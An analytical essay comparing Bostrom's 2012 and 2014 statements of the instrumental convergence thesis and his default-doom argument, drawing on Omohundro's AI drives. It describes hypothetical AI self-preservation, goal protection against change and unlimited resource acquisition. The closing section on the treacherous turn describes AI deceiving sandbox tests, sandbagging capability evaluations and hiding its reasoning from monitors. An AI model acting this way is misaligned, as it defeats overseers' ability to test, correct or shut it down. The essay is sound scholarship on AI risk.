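# Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?"

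## The two passages and the terms needed to read them

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will often need the same means. Whatever a capable agent is after, it will usually do better if it stays in existence, keeps its present goals, improves its thinking and gathers resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a version of the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name. Bostrom stated it as a thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In *Superintelligence* (2014), he reworded the thesis slightly and used it as a premise in an argument that building a machine much cleverer than people could plausibly end in human extinction, or in something about as bad, if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

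Bostrom states the thesis on page 109 of the book, in chapter 7, in two halves joined by the word "implying". In the first half, he writes that there are several instrumental values that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal if it attained them, and that this holds for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". In the second, he concludes that these values are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

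On page 115, the first page of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom combines the thesis with two other ideas. He sees in them together "the outlines of an argument for fearing that a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligent machines "is existential catastrophe".

Page 109 has nothing about harm in it, and page 115 is about the fate of humanity. Both sentences are hedged, but the hedges sit in different places. "Likely" on page 109 goes with what agents will pursue. "Plausible" on page 115 goes with what will happen to the world, and the whole sentence offers only the "outlines" of an argument. Neither has a number attached. It is fair to read the hedges this closely, because in the preface Bostrom tells readers that he placed each qualifier "carefully and deliberately". (He also tells them that many of the book's points are probably wrong.)

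### Which wording comes from which year

Both passages come from the same 2014 book, where the "broad spectrum" wording appears six pages before the sentence about existential catastrophe. Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that the book was published in Britain in July and in the United States in September. The dates of these two sentences therefore don't support the idea that Bostrom first proposed a modest thesis and later drew an alarming conclusion from it.

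The earlier version appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012. It is almost word for word the same, except that Bostrom ends it with "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The later version differs slightly in meaning because "a broad spectrum" describes how varied the agents are rather than how numerous. "Situated" adds that the agent is in some environment where it can act, which was arguably implicit in the phrase about a wide range of situations. A reader can't work out from either wording what share of all possible agents, or of the agents people will actually build, would pursue these goals.

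Both texts also contain stronger versions of the thesis near the formal statement. In the sentence just before that statement in each text, Bostrom writes that some instrumental goals are likely to be pursued by "almost any intelligent agent". In the summary at the head of chapter 7, he omits "likely" and writes that superintelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will nevertheless pursue similar intermediary goals". The abstract of the 2012 paper has much the same sentence.

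Bostrom's position hardens somewhat between 2012 and 2014, but only in how he applies the thesis. The paper's conclusion already contains a passage about a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi, and chapter 8 of the book reuses it with a few words changed.

| Point | 2012 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents are likely to pursue the instrumental goals | "many intelligent agents" | "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" (p. 109) |
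| How the thesis bears on the claim that we cannot assume the pi agent would leave human interests alone | the thesis "suggests" it | the thesis "entails" it (p. 116) |
| How hard the pi agent is to build, compared with one that has humane values | "probably technically easier" | "technically a lot easier" (p. 116) |
| Existential catastrophe as a plausible default outcome | no such sentence | p. 115 |

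The last row contains the main new element. Bostrom ends the 2012 paper by warning that it is dangerous to rely on instrumental values "as a guarantor of safe conduct" in future artificial agents. That is a serious warning, but it concerns one way of trying to make such agents safe. He does not argue there about how creating superintelligence will turn out if nobody takes special care.

### The terms

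The pi agent can illustrate every term in the two passages. Bostrom introduces it on page 107 and returns to it on page 116. Page 107 also introduces an agent that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that maximizes the number of paperclips.

Calculating digits is this agent's *final goal*, the thing it wants for its own sake. Anything it wants because it leads to more digits is an *instrumental goal*. (Bostrom also uses "instrumental values" and "intermediary goals" to mean the same thing.) He describes five kinds of instrumental goal that he expects to be widely shared, and all five apply to the pi agent. It can't calculate digits if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running. It would also stop calculating them if somebody changed its goal to counting sand, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. Better reasoning and better technology would give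 it faster methods, and more hardware and energy would let it calculate more digits. All these reasons follow from wanting digits, so nobody has to build a survival instinct or a desire for power into the agent. An agent that wanted paperclips instead would share most of these instrumental goals, and this overlap is what Bostrom means by "convergent".

In a series of posts about the book, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried in 2014, the academic John Danaher compared these shared goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight is useful in nearly every environment, so lineages with very different histories keep evolving it. Danaher also noted that survival doesn't help an agent whose final goal is immediate self-destruction, which is one reason the thesis covers a wide range of goals rather than all of them. His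 own rule of thumb, that anything so generally useful is likely to be a sub-goal "of all agents", goes further than the formal statement he had just quoted from Bostrom, which covers only a broad spectrum of agents.

Bostrom tentatively defines a *superintelligence* on page 22 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Even an excellent chess program doesn't qualify, because it is good at only one thing, and neither does an ordinary program that prints digits of pi. The pi agent in the example would also be better than people at engineering, strategy and persuasion, and would use all those skills to produce digits. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He doesn't mean wisdom or good judgment about what is worth wanting, and he leaves open whether a superintelligence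 would be conscious.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. It is his answer to readers who feel that no mind that clever could care about something so pointless. He allows a few exceptions. A very dim system may be unable to hold very complicated goals, and an agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom says that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and that it does not follow that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis alone also gives no reason to expect that the first superintelligence will be a pi agent. For that Bostrom needs the further claim he makes on page 107, that it is far easier to write a program that measures how many digits a machine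 has calculated than one that measures human flourishing, so a programmer in a hurry might well choose the pointless goal.

The next two terms are about power, and neither appears in the thesis. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (p. 78). "It" refers to a project that builds machine intelligence, though in later chapters Bostrom also speaks of the superintelligence as holding the advantage. A pi agent running on one guarded computer that people can unplug has no such advantage. It has the same reasons to want more hardware as a pi agent too powerful for anyone to stop, but it can't get that hardware.

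An agent with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a *singleton*. Bostrom first defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level, which could be a democracy, a tyranny or a strong set of enforced global norms. On pages 112 and 113 he writes about a "superintelligent singleton", meaning one agent that faces no significant rivals and can settle global policy alone. The argument about catastrophe depends on this narrower sense. Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from using it to form a singleton. He reminds the reader that "'could' is different from 'would'" at the end of chapter 6, just before he turns to motivation.

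*Existential catastrophe* covers more than human extinction. On page 115 Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. On page 120 he describes the catastrophe as a future "mostly void of whatever we have reason to value". The pi agent shows why the wording is broader than extinction. If it dismantled the Earth and filled the galaxy with machines that calculate digits, intelligent life that originated on Earth would still exist in a sense, because the agent would be an example of it, but everything people have reason to care about would be gone. A future in which the agent let some humans live, with no prospect of ever recovering control of their affairs, could also count as an existential catastrophe.

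The phrase "absent a special effort" in chapter 8 suggests that the "default" outcome is what happens if nobody does anything in particular to prevent it. Some readers have taken "default" to mean the most probable outcome, and the choice of reading affects how much Bostrom is claiming.

### Three questions about the passages

The thesis on page 109 supports an expectation that the pi agent will probably try to get more computing hardware. The sentence on page 115 depends on how much hardware, at whose expense, and whether anyone could stop it, which the formal statement of the thesis does not cover.

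The two passages might contradict each other, or they might be claims of different strength about different things. If they are different claims, part of what Bostrom adds to get from the thesis to chapter 8 is a decisive strategic advantage, one of the terms above, which has no role in the thesis but is central to the chapter.

The wording of the thesis shows whether a writer quoted it from the 2012 paper or the book. Danaher quoted the book's "broad spectrum" wording within weeks of its release. Many philosophers still quote the older "many intelligent agents" wording. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the thesis from page 76 of the 2012 paper, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and *The Veto Variable* (2026) also use the older wording. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the book's arguments and made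 the sentence on page 115 the central thesis of the whole book, with instrumental convergence as one of several inputs.

Writers often quote the thesis from Bostrom's 2012 paper, which can hide the fact that he restated it in his 2014 book, in the chapter just before "Is the default outcome doom?" Thorstad, for example, correctly cites the paper for the wording of the thesis and the book for the argument that power-seeking machines threaten humanity. A reader who sees only the dates will think that two years separate the modest thesis from the alarming argument.

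## 2008 to 2012: how the thesis was first worded and qualified

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) appeared four years before Bostrom's paper and was worded more boldly. Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal is not necessarily harmless, because certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

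Omohundro's usual example was a robot that plays chess. He went through it in ten minutes at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Better algorithms would improve its play for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy, so the robot has a reason to acquire them, and if it cares only about chess, it has no reason to avoid hurting others in the process.

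The more technical part of the argument comes from economics. Suppose an agent prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro cited a theorem that an agent is vulnerable to such losses unless it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. He thought a self-improving AI would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, including ones nobody was exploiting yet, as long as the repair didn't take too many resources. It would end up with clearly defined goals and a strong interest in keeping anyone from changing them.

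The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" limits Omohundro's claim to cases where designers take no precautions. A chess robot carefully built so that it would not resist being switched off would not refute it. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accordingly treats his argument as a claim about "generic AI designs". Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis has no such clause, and only the words "likely" and "many" indicate whether it allows for precautions.

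Bostrom discusses Omohundro in the sixth footnote of the 2012 paper. He calls Omohundro's two papers on the subject "pioneering" and says that the underlying idea is the same as his own. The other paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Bostrom objects mainly to the word "drive". He says it is short and evocative but suggests something like a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals.

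Omohundro had defined "drive" without reference to psychology, so Bostrom's complaint is about the word's connotation. Omohundro did encourage that connotation in the talk, where he compared the tendencies to human drives and said the robot would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom's change of vocabulary also implies, though he doesn't spell it out, that an agent of the kind he describes would have no urge to acquire resources once more resources stopped helping it. An urge can outlast its usefulness, but an instrumental reason disappears when the action no longer serves a goal, just as people would stop filing tax returns if the tax office closed.

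### The two halves of the thesis

Bostrom introduces the thesis in the 2012 paper as a way to predict an AI's behavior. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI could have almost any final goal, but Bostrom describes three ways to make predictions about it. The first is to know what goal the designers wanted and trust that they built it in successfully. The second is to know that the AI is a detailed copy of a human brain and expect it to inherit human motives. The third is to work out what would be useful to the AI whatever its final goal is, which observers can do without knowing anything about that goal. The thesis is the general form of this third method. Bostrom adds that it won't reveal an agent's specific actions, since a superintelligence could think of ways to get resources that would never occur to a person.

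The first half of the formal statement is about what would be useful to agents, and the second half is about what many of them are likely to do. Bostrom joins the halves with "implying that", but the second doesn't follow from the first without further assumptions. For example, fluent Mandarin would improve many people's chances of getting what they want, across a wide range of careers, but most of them will never try to learn it. Some haven't noticed that it would help, some don't want to make the effort, and others have sensibly decided that the years of study would be better spent on something else.

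Bostrom deals with the first two of these explanations fairly directly. He says that a more intelligent agent is more likely, other things being equal, to recognize what would be useful to it, and for this reason he concentrates on superintelligence. Failing to act on a recognized reason is also less of a worry, because intelligence in his sense is largely skill at fitting means to ends, though he allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in this sense in every domain. What an agent would have to give up to get the useful thing is a harder problem. The first half doesn't mention it, and Bostrom takes it up only case by case, in the exceptions he lists later.

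"A wide range of final goals" also describes only goals that an agent could have. How many actual agents will have goals in that range depends on who builds them and how, which the formal statement doesn't cover. Since 2021, philosophers have made this inference from possible goals to actual agents one of their main targets.

Omohundro (2016) left the same gap when he condensed the chess example in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then you should try not to be turned off. This "should" states a reason for the robot to act, as in the first half of Bostrom's thesis. Omohundro then concluded that chess robots "should be self-protective", which could be the same advice or a forecast of what they will do.

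Bostrom's own hedging is uneven within the paper. He claims different amounts in different places:

| Place in the 2012 paper | Which agents | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | those with enough intelligence and "any of a wide range of final goals" | they "will pursue" similar goals |
| Sentence before the formal statement | "almost any intelligent agent" | "likely" |
| Formal statement | "many intelligent agents" | "likely" |
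| End of the section on resources | those that have the convergent reasons and recognize them | the values "would be pursued" |

These wordings do not all make the same claim. If a third of all intelligent agents pursued the goals in question, "many" would be true and "almost any" would be false. The formal statement is the best candidate for the thesis itself, because Bostrom sets it apart and gives it the name. But a reader could fairly take the abstract to predict the behavior of every sufficiently intelligent agent with an ordinary sort of goal.

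### The five categories and their exceptions

The pi agent's reason for self-preservation applies to any agent that can later do something to advance its final goal. Bostrom concludes that even agents with no built-in concern for survival would care about it instrumentally "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He doesn't say to what degree, and a mild preference for staying switched on would fit the wording. He also points out that survival is hard to define for software, which can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself. If a second copy of the pi agent is running elsewhere, the first may lose very little by being shut down.

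For this reason Bostrom thinks that *goal-content integrity*, meaning the preservation of the agent's present final goals, is in a sense more fundamental than survival. The argument for it, which gave the pi agent a reason not to let anyone set it to counting sand, covers final goals only, since any sensible agent changes its instrumental goals when it learns something new. Even for final goals Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

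- Social signaling. An agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners don't trust it. It could respond by adopting the keeping of its promises as a final goal and letting them check that it has really done so.
- Social preferences. Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may change them in order to please those others or to frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals. An agent might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
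- Storage costs. If part of a utility function is expensive to store or process and will almost never make a difference, the agent may delete it.

Omohundro had already described versions of three of these in his talk, leaving out only the second. His version of the first came from the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent might add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and deter its enemies by showing them the change. Omohundro regarded all three as odd cases. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later page on his website, has a more everyday example, in which a very poor system accepts payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products.

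Danaher, in his series for the IEET, doubted that the signaling case was coherent. He thought the agent would surely keep its real goals and pretend to its partners to have different ones. That seems right if the partners can see only how the agent behaves. It is less convincing in the case Bostrom has in mind, where they can inspect its goals and would discover the pretense. Danaher's other worry is harder to dismiss. If agents can change their final goals as easily as these examples suggest, arguments that rely on a superintelligence holding firmly to a bizarre goal become somewhat weaker.

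Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Information is useful for the same reason. In standard models, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. This value is never negative, and it is zero when the information would not affect any decision. Bostrom warns that these models leave out a good deal, such as agents that care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and agents whose minds others can read.

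His exceptions here are probably the most generous in the paper. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Thinking and learning take time, effort and storage, and an agent may prefer to do without. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain. (Bostrom remarks that academics sometimes see something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

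Bostrom also disagrees with Omohundro about how rational an agent has reason to become. Omohundro thought self-improving systems tend toward full economic rationality, while Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to go that far. Bostrom accepts that a clever bookmaker can take money from somebody whose beliefs break the rules of probability, by offering bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. But he says an agent that never meets such bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, has no strong reason to make all its beliefs follow those rules. Omohundro also made an exception for irrationalities that would take too many resources to repair, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

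Bostrom writes that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might then be able to decide what happens to "Earth-originating life and accessible cosmic resources".

Bostrom uses *technological perfection* to mean finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. A program might want algorithms that run faster on the same hardware, and an agent that builds things might want methods that use less material. But new technology takes resources to obtain, learn and integrate with existing technology, and its value depends on the agent's goals. The Luddite handloom weavers, who expected mechanized looms to make their skills worthless, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose an invention that made textile production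 more efficient.

Resource acquisition has much the same justification, since building anything takes materials and energy as well as know-how. But an agent that can't easily gather resources or turn raw matter into something useful may find that getting more isn't worth the effort. The same may be true of an agent that faces rivals of similar power, for example if they have already claimed everything within reach. When a superintelligence can't be sure whether other powerful superintelligences exist, the strategic considerations become complicated in ways that Bostrom says "we do not currently fully comprehend". He accepts that these considerations may be important qualifications to his examples.

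### A superintelligence without rivals

Bostrom makes the paper's boldest claim about a superintelligent singleton, to which most of these exceptions don't apply. He writes that "an extremely wide range of possible final goals" would give such an agent the instrumental goal of "unlimited resource acquisition".

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a singleton would be content with enough hardware to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual reality. The supposition rests on a contrast with people, who often pile up wealth to gain status, mates or influence, whereas a singleton has nobody to impress. He gives two reasons for rejecting it.

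Advanced technology makes raw matter and energy useful for nearly everything. A singleton could use them to think faster and for longer, to create more lives or simulated civilizations, or to build backups and defenses. Those projects could easily use up more than one planet.

The other reason is that expansion comes to require few resources. Once a singleton can build a *von Neumann probe*, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself, it needs to launch only one successful probe. The copies can gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, assuming nobody else lives there, so even a small benefit would justify the project. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest distant matter. It could use the matter to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and to keep strengthening the planet's defenses.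 Each addition would bring much less benefit than the last but would also take fewer resources, so the process "might well continue indefinitely".

An obvious objection is that an impatient agent would stop caring about gains so far away. In a footnote, Bostrom replies that impatience shrinks distant costs as well as distant gains. Suppose that launching one more probe a hundred million years from now would cost 1 unit of resources and bring in 10, and that the agent discounts anything so remote to a billionth of its face value. Seen from today, the probe costs a billionth of 1 and earns a billionth of 10, so it is still worth launching. The gain arrives somewhat later than the cost, which reduces it a little further, and a sufficiently impatient agent might decline after all. Bostrom himself includes a very high discount rate among the reasons why a singleton might leave some technology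 undeveloped. (The others are that it foresees no use for the technology, that development costs too much, that one of its final values forbids it, that the technology could threaten its internal stability, and that it has made a binding commitment not to proceed.)

"Unlimited" here means that the agent's goal has no stopping point. There is still a physical limit, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry the remaining matter out of reach.

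Bostrom can make such a strong claim from a list with so many exceptions because a large share of them depend on other agents: partners who need reassurance, experts who can give advice, and competitors who got there first. He removes these by supposing that the agent has no significant rivals or opposition. He also supposes mature technology, which removes most of the exceptions about cost. The claim is therefore much more plausible for a singleton than for intelligent agents in general. Its practical importance depends on whether any agent ever gets into that position, which the formal statement of the thesis doesn't cover.

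### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Some goals look too modest to lead to any of this. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal, but one that wants exactly 32 should be able to make them and stop. Bostrom discusses this case in another footnote.

He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, so it chooses whatever gives it the best chance of having its 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. It can use extra resources to check them and fix anything it finds wrong. It can then keep checking, because each round still raises its chance of success, though by less than the round before.

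Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance of a fault when the agent finishes, and that each round of checking and repair removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The chance is one in a hundred after one round and one in a thousand after two, and it never reaches zero. If checking has no downside, the agent always does slightly better by running another round. Now suppose instead that each round is as bad for the agent as a one-in-a-million chance of a fault. The first five rounds are still worthwhile, and they reduce the chance of a fault to one in a million. A sixth round would remove only nine tenths of that, so the agent stops.

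Bostrom writes in the footnote that such an agent "could pursue unlimited resource acquisition", provided that this had no relevant cost for it, and that it would go on testing only as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. So the example shows that an agent that maximizes may not limit its behavior even when its goal is limited, but not that every agent with a small goal would try to take over everything. An agent that was satisfied with being 99 percent sure would stop testing after a round or two.

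The cost also has to be a cost "to the agent". If the agent took metal from a hospital to build better measuring equipment, the harm to the hospital would not change the agent's calculation unless its final goal gave some weight to hospitals or somebody could penalize it. People can usually penalize a thief, but they could not penalize a singleton, so a singleton is the kind of agent most likely to meet Bostrom's condition.

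### When circumstances change

In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom writes that the pi agent would "in many situations" have a convergent reason to gather matter and energy without limit and, if it could, to get rid of anything that might endanger it or its goals. In a footnote to that sentence, he adds that humans might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

This is looser than what he wrote a page earlier. There he attributed the goal of acquiring unlimited resources to a superintelligent singleton, and said that agents with rivals had reasons to hold back. In the conclusion, "in many situations" stands in for that condition, and a reader who skipped the section on resources wouldn't know how much the phrase has to cover. As in the first half of the thesis, Bostrom is also writing about reasons here, and an agent can have a reason to do something but a better reason not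 to.

Bostrom says it might be possible to arrange things so that the pi agent's best way of getting digits is to promote human welfare or to do what its creators intended. For example, people might control its electricity and supply it only while the agent is useful to them. The agent would then behave well in order to get more digits.

The agent may stop cooperating if it gains its own power supply and people are then only occupying land where it could put more computers. Bostrom's test is whether the agent "expects a greater number of decimals of pi" if it destroys the human species than if it goes on cooperating. Once it does, he writes, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". This can happen without any malfunction or change in the agent's final goal, so people could not infer from a long record of helpfulness how it would act once it no longer needed them.

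Bostrom writes "if and when" and does not estimate how likely such a change is. In his last sentence he limits the warning to agents that people intend to become superintelligent and that might be able to use their superintelligence to gain extreme power and influence.

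## 2014: what the chapter on the default outcome argues

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reuses the ending of his 2012 paper, adding a claim about power before it and a conclusion about extinction after it. The whole default-outcome argument takes little more than a page of the Oxford University Press edition (pages 115 and 116). He spends most of the remaining ten pages on ways obvious precautions might fail.

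Bostrom opens the chapter by conceding that the loose link between intelligence and final goals, and the "ominous convergence" in instrumental goals, "do not matter much" for weak agents, which are easy to control and can do little damage. They matter for the first superintelligence because it "might well" get a decisive strategic advantage. From the start, then, he makes the danger depend on power as well as goals.

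### How one machine could get so far ahead

The first premise is that the first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then form a singleton and determine the future of intelligent life that began on Earth. Bostrom argues for this premise through much of chapters 4 to 6, so he only restates it in chapter 8.

In chapter 4 he writes the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

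dI/dt = O / R

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system), and *R* is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain.

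On page 76, Bostrom gives the example of a system whose capability doubles every 18 months while people do the work of improving it. If recalcitrance keeps falling in inverse proportion to the system's power, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. He offers this only as an illustration. The pattern would break down near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner, and he admits on page 77 that the real shape of the recalcitrance curve is still unclear.

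Rapid growth produces a single dominant machine only if the second project is far enough behind the first. Bostrom looks at six twentieth-century technologies, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and finds gaps of roughly 1 to 60 months between the leader and the nearest rival (p. 80). If a machine goes from human level to superintelligence in days, even a one-month lead lets the leader finish before any other project starts. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks a fast or medium transition is more likely than a slow one but doesn't rule out a slow one.

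In Bostrom's medium case, two projects can be in takeoff at once and one can still win outright. Suppose takeoff takes a year, with the crossover after nine months, and the leader starts six months before its rival. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is six months in and still three months short of the crossover. The leader could then disable the rival and make its lead permanent. Bostrom calls a scenario of this kind "a serious possibility" (p. 83), which is about as strong a claim as the "might" in the premise requires.

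### What it would want, and why that could kill everyone

For the second premise, Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, which he writes suggests that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, concern for others and a taste for refined culture. The thesis doesn't show which goals a real machine might have, so he adds that an agent whose only goal is to calculate pi is much easier to build than one that values human welfare. He concludes that the first superintelligence may have a "random or reductionistic final goal" of this kind, "absent a special effort" (p. 116).

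A reductionistic goal here is one that reduces to something simple and countable, like digits. The point about ease supports "reductionistic" better than "random", because a programmer in a hurry would choose a countable goal on purpose. Bostrom gives no separate reason on these pages to expect a random goal.

The phrase "absent a special effort" occurs only in this premise, so it describes a world in which nobody makes a special effort to shape the machine's goals. Bostrom postpones the separate question of whether anybody tries to stop the machine from dominating the world.

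The third premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent that wanted only digits, paperclips or a count of sand grains would "in many situations" have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. The conclusion of the 2012 paper has the same sentence, but it is better supported in the book because the first premise has already introduced the condition that the agent has no serious rivals.

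Bostrom then combines the premises into an interim conclusion made up of three claims of different strengths. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future of life that began on Earth. It "could easily" have "non-anthropomorphic final goals", meaning it would want things no human would want, and it "would likely" have instrumental reasons to keep gathering resources without a set limit.

The second and third parts of the interim conclusion differ slightly from their premises. "Non-anthropomorphic" covers any goal unlike a human one, a much larger class than random or easily counted goals, so the change from "may" to "could easily" is reasonable. The third premise was about an agent with a goal like calculating pi, while the interim conclusion is about the first superintelligence, whatever its goal. "Would likely" still applies to having reasons, not to acting on them.

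Bostrom gives no probabilities for the three parts. If, for illustration, their chances were 40, 50 and 80 percent, each assuming the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 16 percent. That outcome would be plausible but far from the most probable. With 80, 90 and 95 percent, the chance would be about 68 percent. His wording doesn't make clear which is closer to what he had in mind.

The last step of the argument is that human bodies consist of useful material ("conveniently located atoms") and that people depend on many more resources nearby. The second fact probably matters more, since a machine that covered the farmland with computers would starve people even if it had no use for their atoms. Bostrom concludes that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct" (p. 116).

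This conclusion is narrower than the sentence about existential catastrophe on the previous page. Bostrom partly addresses the difference in an endnote on page 281, which adds futures in which people survive in a very poor state or permanently lose much of their potential, and the danger that countries racing to build superintelligence will go to war before it is built.

John Danaher set out the argument in numbered steps on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, and worded the conclusion more cautiously. Bostrom's sentence describes a possible outcome, whereas Danaher claims only that the first superintelligence "could have the power and reason" to do things that lead to extinction.

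### What changed in the reused passage

The two best-known changes from the 2012 paper both make the passage stronger. The first, from "probably technically easier" to "technically a lot easier", is smaller than it looks, because near the start of the paper Bostrom had already written, without "probably", that an AI with a simple goal like the pi agent's "would be easier" to create. He is more confident in the book, but he also gives more of an argument, adding a comparison on page 107 between counting digits and measuring human flourishing.

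The change from "suggests" to "entails" could mislead a reader who remembers only the verb into thinking that Bostrom deduces a catastrophe from the thesis. He writes that the thesis entails that "we cannot blithely assume" a pi agent would limit its activities so as to spare human interests. This is a modest claim. If a broad spectrum of agents is likely to seek resources, nobody is entitled to take for granted that this agent won't.

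Bostrom made several less conspicuous changes as well:

- In 2012 he wrote that we cannot assume the agent would not "materially infringe" on human interests. In the book he drops "materially", which if anything weakens the claim, since it is easier to doubt that an agent will do no harm at all than to doubt that it will do no serious harm.
- The remark that humans "certainly constitute physical resources" moves up from a footnote into the main text.
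- The paper grants that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence with humane values. In the book he says he will consider later whether this might be possible.
- He leaves out the sentence about arranging matters so that the agent's best way to get digits is to serve people.

The third change may matter most for the tone of the passage. Bostrom concedes in the paper that success is possible, but in the book he leaves the question open.

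### The loose ends

Right after the line about extinction, Bostrom writes, "There are some loose ends in this reasoning." He names two. A project might prevent its superintelligence from obtaining a decisive strategic advantage, or it might shape the machine's final goals so that achieving them also satisfies human values. These correspond to the first and second premises. He doesn't list instrumental convergence as a loose end.

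He also grants that it "might seem incredible" that any project would release such a machine without strong grounds for trusting it, or that wider society would fail to shut the project down in time. He spends much of the rest of the chapter answering the first objection.

The chapter's title is a question, and so is the heading over the page that contains the argument. It would be easy to dismiss the question marks, and the "plausible" on page 115, as ordinary academic caution if Bostrom had not insisted in the preface that he chose every qualifier on purpose. He adds on page viii that even these are not enough without a general admission that he may be wrong. (He goes on to say that he thinks the alternatives are substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now.)

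If every qualifier is deliberate, a sentence without one should also be read at full strength. On page vii, Bostrom writes that an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences", and then adds, "Our fate would be sealed." Neither sentence contains a "might", though both depend on such a machine existing.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues on pages 116 to 119 that an unfriendly AI could pass a safety test in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where it can do no damage. If people release an AI only when it behaves well, then good behavior in the sandbox is a convergent instrumental goal. A friendly AI wants to get out so that it can help, and an unfriendly one so that it can pursue its own goal. Either will pass if it is clever enough to understand the test.

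Bostrom extends the point to tests of ability. An unfriendly AI might underreport its progress or deliberately fail the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone before it is strong. Programmers might secretly watch its inner workings, but a clever enough AI would suspect this and "adjust its thinking accordingly".

In the 2012 paper, the pi agent's behavior took a "sinister turn" when its circumstances changed. The agent in the book can foresee the change and behave well to bring it about. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it "strikes, forms a singleton", and starts to reshape the world to suit its final goals.

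Bostrom tells a story to show how sensible people could miss the danger. Over some decades, driverless trucks and military robots cause accidents, which engineers trace to the machines' poor judgment. Smarter machines have fewer accidents, so everyone concludes from the data that smarter AI is safer. By the time a team has a promising general AI in its sandbox, anyone who objects has to argue against a long record of false alarms, a clear safety trend, several large industries and excellent test results. The researchers let the AI out, and the story ends with humanity going "into the whirling knives". Bostrom uses the story to show how it "could be the case" that greater intelligence makes AI safer up to a point and more dangerous beyond it. He doesn't estimate how often events would go this way.

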